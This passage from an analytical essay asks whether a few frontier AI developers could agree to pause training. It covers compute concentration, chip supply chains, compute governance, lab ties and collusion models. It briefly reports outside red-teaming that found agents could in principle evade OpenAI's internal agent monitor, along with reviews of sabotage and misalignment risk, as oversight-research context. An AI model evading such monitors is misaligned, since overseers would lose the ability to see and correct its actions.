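Other developers are harder to place. Z.AI, a Chinese company, ranked just ahead of Google in September. On the revised index in October, the best released models from Z.AI and DeepSeek scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists a model from the phone maker Xiaomi among those that Kimi overtook. The French company Mistral is further back. On a private coding test that Amazon (2026) ran when it launched its Ergo model, Mistral Large 4 scored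 39 out of 100, compared with 65 for Ergo and 85 for Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon chose the test and had a product to sell, but it reported that the leading closed models beat Ergo by a wide margin.

If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped for seven months, as the biologists did, and the others kept improving at their recent pace, Moonshot and Amazon would both catch up before the halt ended. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' real lead could be longer than the public figures suggest. Still, a halt of that length would probably need at least seven participants.

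The group that has signed a safety accord is smaller. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. Moonshot and Amazon did not sign.

### What a training run costs, and who has the chips

The leading developers do not publish the cost of a single training run, but their total spending sets an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*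 (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, its final runs that year cost less than $4 billion in total.

A run can also cost much less than that. The opening section's example of 30,000 chips running for three months would cost a little under $200 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Many companies could raise that sum. They would also have to pay for the experiments that come before a successful run and for people who know how to conduct them, and these probably keep out more would-be developers than the price of the run.

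Epoch AI measures a developer's compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It estimates these totals for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, best estimate | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | mainly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
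| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | mainly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

By these estimates, OpenAI could have carried out 58 of the 30,000-chip runs at once, and SpaceXAI 20. Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, yet its models led the index for much of the autumn. SpaceXAI started the year with about a third as much as OpenAI and caught up with it in August. Moonshot is not among the five. A developer seems to need a certain amount of compute to compete, but having more does not seem to guarantee a better model.

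The five developers' estimates add up to 6.1 million H100s. About 16 million were operating worldwide, so the five used roughly 38% of the total. If companies take longer to install new chips than Epoch AI assumes, only 12 million may have been running, and the share would be about half. The other chips served smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and tasks such as choosing which videos and advertisements people see. If 16 million were operating, these other users had almost 10 million H100s. In principle, that is enough for about 300 more of the 30,000-chip runs, although most of those chips were busy and they were spread across many sites.

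Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little, so two of the three leading developers could not train a frontier model if the companies that rent them compute stopped doing so.

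Some of the companies that rent computing power to AI developers also compete with them. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own lab tries to overtake Anthropic, and Amazon now has Ergo. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of another, Colossus 2. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control the compute used this way and may be unable to move it to research.

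The concentration is even greater by country. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of leading models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters and China has 15%, though its data covered at most a fifth of the world's total. Figures for China are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips, and a company based in one country may rent or build data centres in another.

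### The companies behind the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, and it also supplies the software that most AI researchers use to program them. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's chips are substitutes. TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Chips from start-ups matter much less so far. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counted 264 citations in research papers for the most popular start-up chip, made by Groq, and more than 6,500 for a single Nvidia graphics card. Nvidia has since acquired Groq.

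These competing designers nearly all rely on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Anthropic trains on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, so it could cope with losing any one designer, but it would be in serious trouble without TSMC. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but neither has the spare capacity to replace TSMC, and adapting a design to either company's manufacturing process takes a year or more.

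TSMC in turn depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers, and for each layer a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon disc coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns. Older machines use light of 193 nanometres, while ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, produced by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. ASML took about two decades to turn this idea into a commercial product, and no other company sells such a machine. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with the older light by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

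An AI processor also needs memory that can deliver a model's parameters fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers achieve this by stacking layers of memory right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC does much of the delicate work of joining memory and processor in one package.

So very few companies could stop the supply. ASML alone could prevent new factories from opening, and TSMC could stop most deliveries of new chips within months. Three memory makers acting together could do the same. None of them could switch off a chip that a customer already has.

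### Proposals for governing compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can use this supply chain to govern AI because compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, regulators can count chips and operations, and suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, whereas anyone who learns an algorithm can use it. The small number of suppliers also makes compute easier to control. The paper proposed that governments use compute to find out who is building powerful models, influence who can build them, and enforce rules. It also warned that such powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control over AI.

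Chips are easier to control than Cohen's plasmid in one respect, because anyone who had the plasmid could grow more copies of it in bacteria, while having a chip doesn't enable someone to make more.

The mildest proposal is to make developers report large training runs, and governments have tried it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The 30,000-chip run, at 9 × 10^25 operations, would have been below the American threshold but above the European one.

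Regulators would need a way to check the reports. Chip sellers could tell them how many chips each customer bought, owners could declare where they installed them, and cloud companies could identify customers who rented enough to reach the threshold. If a company had bought 100,000 chips and could account for only 70,000, the missing 30,000 would be enough for the run in the example. Public information is too vague for this kind of accounting. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind differ by 1.5 million H100s, enough for about fifty such runs.

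Limits on supply go further. A government could require a licence to buy chips in bulk and grant it only to buyers who accepted conditions, much as Cohen set conditions for sharing his plasmid. It could also cap the total number of chips sold. American export controls already restrict what Chinese companies may buy. A worldwide cap would quickly slow the growth of compute, because much of the world's stock is new. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the chips in place at the end of the year were added during it.

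However, a cap on total chip sales would not immediately limit the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if nobody sold another chip, they could in theory multiply their compute by five or more by outbidding everyone else who rents it. This room for growth is shrinking. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, a cap on sales would limit them directly.

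The most demanding proposals would check what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit (2023) described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the parameters it was working on, and inspectors would later read the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips. The developer would have to show which training run had produced them and hand over its records. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the calculation to check that the records were genuine.

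Inspectors would need surprisingly few chips. If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of a developer's chips and inspectors examine *s* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one chip from the run = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

Suppose OpenAI had 1.74 million chips and used 30,000 of them, or 1.7%, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examined 173 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run. This assumes they have a complete list of the chips, every chip in the run stored a fingerprint, and nobody has tampered with the chips. These conditions would be hard to meet, especially for chips that were not designed to store fingerprints.

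### Where the controls could fail

The companies that supply AI compute make money from its use, whereas the NIH earned nothing from the experiments it funded and Boyer gave his enzyme away. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and SpaceXAI's decision to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic shows that a supplier will readily help a competitor that pays. A cloud company that refused to host a training run would probably lose the customer to another cloud company. TSMC and ASML face less competition, but refusing orders would still lose them sales and disappoint their shareholders. There is little reason to expect any of these companies to enforce a halt unless a government makes them.

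Governments could do so, and this is where compute most resembles NIH money. The United States has authority over Nvidia and the big cloud companies, and influence over ASML because the company's machines contain American parts. A strict cap on chips would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The small group that had to agree would then be a few governments, and developers would obey whether or not they trusted their rivals. So far the American government has shown little interest in using this power at home. Mascellino reports that Trump called the September accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

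A government that changed its mind would still have to deal with the chips that companies have already bought, equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Chips work for years, and Epoch AI points out that companies can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute. Developers that rent their chips would be the easiest to cut off. An order to the cloud companies could do this to OpenAI and Anthropic within days. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of the chips they use, so a government would have to inspect or close their data centres. An order to the cloud companies alone would therefore stop two of the leaders but not their competitors, which would give those two little reason to support it.

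Training is also hard to tell apart from other work. Developers use the same chips to train models, test ideas and answer users' questions. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, much of the computing goes to generating answers, which looks like ordinary use from outside. Meta also trains large neural networks to choose advertisements and posts. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and how much traffic passes between them, but it usually can't see the data. A customer could also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several clouds or into stages.

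Rules that cover only training runs, such as a halt on new ones, would miss some improvements, because a developer can get better results from an existing model by spending more compute on each answer. In Artificial Analysis' tests in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task.

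## Are the frontier developers a community?

The heads of the five AI developers that signed the September accord form only ten pairs, compared with 55 among the signatories of the 1974 letter. Some of the five have known one another for a decade. If each company had 1,000 researchers, they would form about 12.5 million pairs, mostly of strangers. The strongest ties are among researchers, but executives and boards decide whether a training run goes ahead. The companies also hide their plans from one another.

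### Former colleagues

The leading labs share much of their history. Three of their five heads were once at OpenAI, and two of those three later founded rivals to it. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI and became its head of research, then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

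Some of the field's basic methods also came from collaboration between labs. In 2017 six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how to train a model on people's judgements of which of two results was better. Chatbot developers still use versions of this method. The six included Amodei, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Jan Leike, who later led safety research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Another, Paul Christiano, later founded the Alignment Research Center. One of its teams became METR, a nonprofit that now evaluates the leading labs' models.

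Researchers still move between the labs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind's engineers the ratio was nearly eleven to one. In June 2025 Meta announced eleven hires for its new AI lab, seven of them from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. In January 2026 two founders of Thinking Machines, a start-up begun by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI. By now a senior researcher at one leading lab probably has former colleagues at most of the others. But the moves are evidence of rivalry as well as friendship, because the labs were bidding against each other for these people.

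Researchers at rival labs also write papers together, especially about safety. In July 2025, staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper urged developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning and notice bad intentions, which is often possible with current models. That October, researchers from the same three companies published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they defeated twelve existing defences against attempts to trick a model into misbehaving.

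The most striking cooperation took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had released, with some of the safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that one OpenAI model, o3, behaved at least as well as its own models, while two others were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies published the results, including the unflattering ones. However, neither learned how the other trained its models or what it planned to train next. Before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. It promised to keep allowing safety tests.

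The developers also have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people misusing them, and worrying new capabilities. This gives safety staff a regular way to reach their counterparts, whereas the biologists of 1974 mostly used the telephone. The agreement doesn't commit anyone to disclose or delay a planned training run, and antitrust law makes competitors wary of making such commitments. The first six members did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

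### Who could stop a training run

Berg ran his own laboratory and could postpone an experiment without asking anyone. The laboratory heads who signed the 1974 letter were promising to change their own work. A senior researcher at a frontier developer can argue against a training run, refuse to work on it, resign, or sign an open letter, as employees did in July 2026. None of this stops the run unless the company's leaders agree.

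At some companies, very few people would have to agree. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control more than half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. So few people could decide even faster than Berg's committee, which had to persuade the heads of other laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have more complicated governance, intended to let safety outweigh profit. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors.

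OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove him and then signed the employees' letter asking for his return. The episode is relevant to whether a board could order a pause in a training run, although the dispute was not about that. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out without the staff's support. The episode also suggests that researchers could stop a run if nearly all of them threatened to leave. However, many of OpenAI's employees owned a stake in the company and stood to lose money if it fell behind.

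Employees have occasionally stopped smaller projects. About 4,000 Google employees signed a protest in 2018 against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. Google could give up that contract without much harm to its business, whereas a frontier developer that stopped training would risk its main product.

Investors add to that pressure, whereas no signatory of the 1974 letter had to consider a share price. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from a stock market listing that would value it at $2 trillion. People who buy shares at that valuation expect very rapid growth, and an executive who wanted to slow down would have to persuade them. The executive might also face resistance in Washington, where officials have repeatedly dismissed the labs' calls for oversight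 as attempts to get rules that favour them.

### What rivals can see

Mertz described the planned SV40 experiment at a workshop, and Pollack objected before anyone had put the DNA into bacteria. This openness was useful partly because scientists are poor judges of how safe their own work is. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed people who considered their own experiments safe but accepted that other people's might not be. If AI developers share this tendency, the people most likely to notice a danger in a training run are at other labs, and they usually know nothing about the run.

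Until about 2020, AI labs published most of their methods. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Other developers became more secretive too. Stanford researchers score the largest developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

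Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, but they have signed confidentiality agreements that their former employers may enforce. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain trade secrets. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, was already suing OpenAI over its conversion from a charity into a business. Whatever the merits of these cases, they give engineers reason to be careful about what they say. A researcher who described an employer's next experiment to people at another institution, as Mertz did in 1971, could now be sued.

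The developers also quarrel in public. Anthropic's advertisements during the 2026 Super Bowl mocked the introduction of advertising in AI chatbots, and Altman called Anthropic's advertisements dishonest. The biologists at Asilomar quarrelled too, so bad feeling doesn't rule out cooperation. But the biologists could check a rival's claims by reading a paper and repeating the experiment, and AI companies have no such way to check what their rivals say about training runs.

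### Outsiders who look on behalf of everyone else

Independent evaluators might do some of what the biologists' openness did. A developer shows a few outsiders its code, documents and unreleased models. They check its claims and publish their conclusions, leaving out trade secrets. Rivals, governments and the public can then rely on the conclusions without learning the developer's methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reasoning, explaining that some evidence about its models' safety could help criminals and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

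METR did most of this work in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so four of the five accord signatories have let the same outsiders examine them. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

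Outsiders can find things that a company has missed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks in which one employee each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. They read OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found that the system did not cover all of the agents' activity and that agents could in principle have evaded it in several ways, which nobody could have established from published material. They examined the system only as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI has since said that it fixed the problems affecting its working safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A halt would need repeated checks, since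 a company could resume training after passing one.

Evaluators can also test whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research. If METR had only had Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not consider whether the company was right to withhold it.

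A review is limited by the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent, but could not independently check whether the report described the company's systems accurately. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a less confident company might have used that right.

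Anthropic has since given evaluators much deeper access. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October with access similar to that of its staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings.

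In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe in general terms what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Readers cannot see enough of the evidence to decide who was right.

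Evaluators might find it easier to confirm a halt than to judge whether a model is safe. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. But someone with access to a company's computer records could probably tell whether it is running a large training job, and the answer would not reveal how the company trains its models. METR did not attempt this in any of its 2026 reviews, because no developer had asked it to certify a halt.

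Rivals would also have to believe the evaluators. SE Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no powers that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Olson found that industry sceptics considered METR's links to Anthropic unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

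Personal ties made Pollack's warning to Berg more effective in 1971. But Pollack only had to persuade Berg, and did not have to convince a suspicious competitor that Berg had stopped. AI evaluators need to know the labs well enough to understand what they are seeing, and the people who do have often worked at one or have friends there.

Outside scrutiny also remains uneven. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and systems and two of OpenAI's. SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Amazon did not take part in the pilot. OpenAI could learn a fair amount about Anthropic from METR, but very little about whether SpaceXAI was holding back.

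### Punishment, money and professional duty

A biologist who broke the moratorium risked offending people who could damage his career. An AI company that broke an agreement to pause would be more likely to gain from doing so. Customers would probably prefer its better model, and investors would follow them. Other labs could criticise the company or stop selling it access to their models, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025, but a frontier developer can manage without a competitor's model.

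The most serious penalty for breaking a pause might come from a company's own researchers, because few people have their skills and rivals would gladly hire them. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Losing hundreds of researchers could slow a company's work considerably. But when only the most worried people leave, the company keeps going and has fewer people inside who might object to its next decision.

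The biologists also depended on the same funder, the NIH. The AI developers share some investors. Nvidia has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft into both OpenAI and Anthropic. In principle these investors could press several labs to stop at the same time. But Nvidia profits when developers buy more chips, and both Nvidia and Microsoft would lose money if the labs they own shares in stopped growing. Google and Meta pay for their research mainly out of advertising revenue, so no outside funder has much influence over them.

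AI researchers belong to a profession in a loose sense. They attend the same conferences, review one another's papers and care about their reputations. But they need no licence, and no professional body can stop them from practising. They are bound by contract to keep their employer's secrets, and professional courtesy requires them to do little for researchers elsewhere. The Asilomar biologists had no licences either, but they depended on one another for credit, materials and promotion, whereas an AI researcher at a leading lab gets computing power, colleagues and pay from one company.

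Professional unity may still affect government policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that the structure of a field affects how well its members can influence policy. They suggest that nanotechnology researchers lost influence in the early 2000s after a public quarrel turned their field into a caricature. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s did better by agreeing on specific goals and cultivating both American officials and Soviet colleagues. They helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Brief examples like these can't establish a general rule, and Stix and Maas were writing about people who work on AI policy rather than companies that build AI. They also note that people can agree on a practical measure for different reasons. Researchers at rival labs might support the same measure, for example, if some feared that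 AI would escape human control and others feared that criminals would misuse it.

The missile scientists had no more power to cancel a weapons programme than today's AI researchers have to cancel a training run. The scientists had to persuade governments, which took years, while Berg's committee needed only a few months.

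## Do fewer actors make restraint easier?

Friendship and professional duty seem too weak to make the frontier developers keep to a pause. But rivals sometimes restrain themselves out of self-interest, and economists have long argued that this is easier when there are few of them.

The standard argument that fewer actors make restraint easier comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Someone who pays the full cost of something that benefits a whole group gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose a safety precaution would cost one company $2 billion and save its industry $6 billion. With two equal companies, each would save $3 billion, so either would pay for the precaution even if its rival did nothing. With ten, each would save only $0.6 billion, so none would pay for it alone. Olson added that small groups are easier to organise and that their members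 notice when someone stops contributing.

He was less hopeful about companies that restrict what they sell. A union will accept some members who contribute little, but firms that hold back output lose customers to any rival that stays out and expands. They therefore need nearly every firm to join, which lets each one demand better terms for doing so. A pause among seven AI developers would have the same problem, because the last one to sign could ask for a great deal.

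Small groups may also do better even when nobody reasons strategically. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, simulated 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20, who tended to copy those doing better than themselves. Following an ethical norm lowered a researcher's payoff, but if too few members followed it, everyone in the group risked a loss. Norms spread more easily in small groups, because one person's choice was more likely to decide whether the group succeeded. However, each group in the simulation succeeded or failed on its own. That fits an ethical norm one lab can adopt alone better than it fits a pause, which achieves little if other labs carry on.

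### How quickly must the others notice?

A simple game shows how the number of firms affects an agreement between them. Suppose *n* equal firms agree not to train new models. They keep selling their existing ones and split a total profit of *V* each month. If one firm secretly trains a better model, it takes all of *V* each month for *L* months. Then the others find out, the agreement collapses, and competition reduces every firm's profit to zero. Each firm values a dollar next month at *d* dollars now, where *d* is less than 1.

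A firm that always holds back earns *V*/*n* every month, which is worth

(*V*/*n*) × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = *V* / (*n*(1 − *d*))

A firm that cheats earns *V* for *L* months and nothing afterwards, which is worth

*V* × (1 + *d* + … + *d*^(*L*−1)) = *V*(1 − *d*^*L*) / (1 − *d*)

Holding back pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*d*^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The longest period of cheating that the agreement can survive is therefore ln(1 − 1/*n*) / ln *d* months.

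| Number of firms | Months of undetected cheating the agreement can survive, *d* = 0.95 | The same, *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 28.6 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| 13 | 1.6 | 8.0 |

Four firms can tolerate nearly three times as much undetected cheating as ten, whatever the value of *d*. A value of 0.95 a month implies great impatience, since it makes a dollar a year from now worth 54 cents today. But *d* can also include the chance that the market will still exist in its present form next month, and AI companies may not be confident that it will.

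A delay in detecting a company that cheats matters only once the company begins to profit. A frontier training run can take months, so if inspectors found the run before the company released or used the model, the company would gain nothing.

In practice, detecting a cheat depends partly on chance. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, derives a condition for agreements in which a cheat has a fixed chance of setting off an alarm each month. With the profits in the game above, the agreement holds only if that chance is at least (*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)/*d*. At *d* = 0.95, the minimum is 16% a month for four firms, 47% for ten and 100% for twenty. With more than twenty, the agreement fails even if the others always notice within a month. The condition assumes no false alarms, but real companies might mistake a rival's lucky breakthrough for cheating and end a pause that everyone was observing.

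All of this depends on the cheat losing everything in the end. Suppose instead that it keeps a fraction *f* of *V* for good, perhaps because its customers stay or because its new model helps it build the next one. The condition becomes

*d*^*L* ≥ (1 − 1/*n*) / (1 − *f*)

If a firm that cheats keeps a fifth of the market's profits, four firms can tolerate only 1.3 months of cheating, and five firms can tolerate none. Once *f*, the share the cheating firm keeps, is larger than 1/*n*, no detection is fast enough, because the firm keeps more than the equal share it would earn through restraint. If it keeps everything, cheating is worth *n* times as much as restraint. Punishment then deters no one, so even two firms would cheat, and reducing the number of firms from ten to two would not help.

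Leads at the AI frontier have been short so far, as Google's quick return to first place showed. But a company deciding whether to cheat cares about the lead it might gain next, and AI is doing a growing share of AI research. If the leading labs come to believe that a few months' head start could become permanent, being few will do little to restrain them.

### Sellers in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested how the number of sellers affects their ability to show restraint when it is in their joint interest. In *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), participants ran imaginary firms in markets of two, three, four or five, with everything else kept the same. In each of 25 rounds, they decided how much to produce without talking to one another, and the price fell as total production rose. They faced the same rivals throughout, so they could respond to a rival's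 restraint by producing less themselves.

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. The firms' combined profit is highest when they produce 49.5 units in total. If two firms have agreed to do that, either can raise its profit by 12.5% in a single round by breaking the agreement and producing more. With four firms, the gain is 56%, because the firm that breaks the agreement starts with a smaller share and takes customers from three rivals.

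Firms in some of the two-firm markets colluded, keeping output below the level that purely self-interested firms would choose. Output in three-firm markets was roughly at that level. No firms colluded in markets of four or five, and in some of those markets competition eliminated nearly all profits.

More time helps pairs collude, but not larger groups. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds, the two-firm markets gradually became collusive, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other studies in which markets with fewer firms were more collusive, mostly when participants could not communicate.

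Communication makes a large difference. In 2012 Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann reported an experiment in which groups of two, four, six or eight sellers could exchange messages. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and many groups went on colluding after messaging ended. Four is therefore many for people who have to guess each other's intentions, but perhaps not for executives who can telephone one another. Unlike AI developers, however, the participants could work out their rivals' total output from the price after every round, and they faced no risk that a rival would win the market for good.

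### Racing without an agreement

Even without an agreement, fewer developers might be safer, because each might race less hard. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity, *e*, towards one another. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

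In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But because it already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, it also adds ε/*n* to the chance that it causes a disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by lowering its safety.

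The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table. Knowing each other's skill also makes it more dangerous, especially with two teams. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead, so it takes large risks when the gap is small. Teams that know nothing about skill levels have no particular rival to react to.

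There are exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only unskilled teams take risks and, with more teams, the winner is less likely to be unskilled. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

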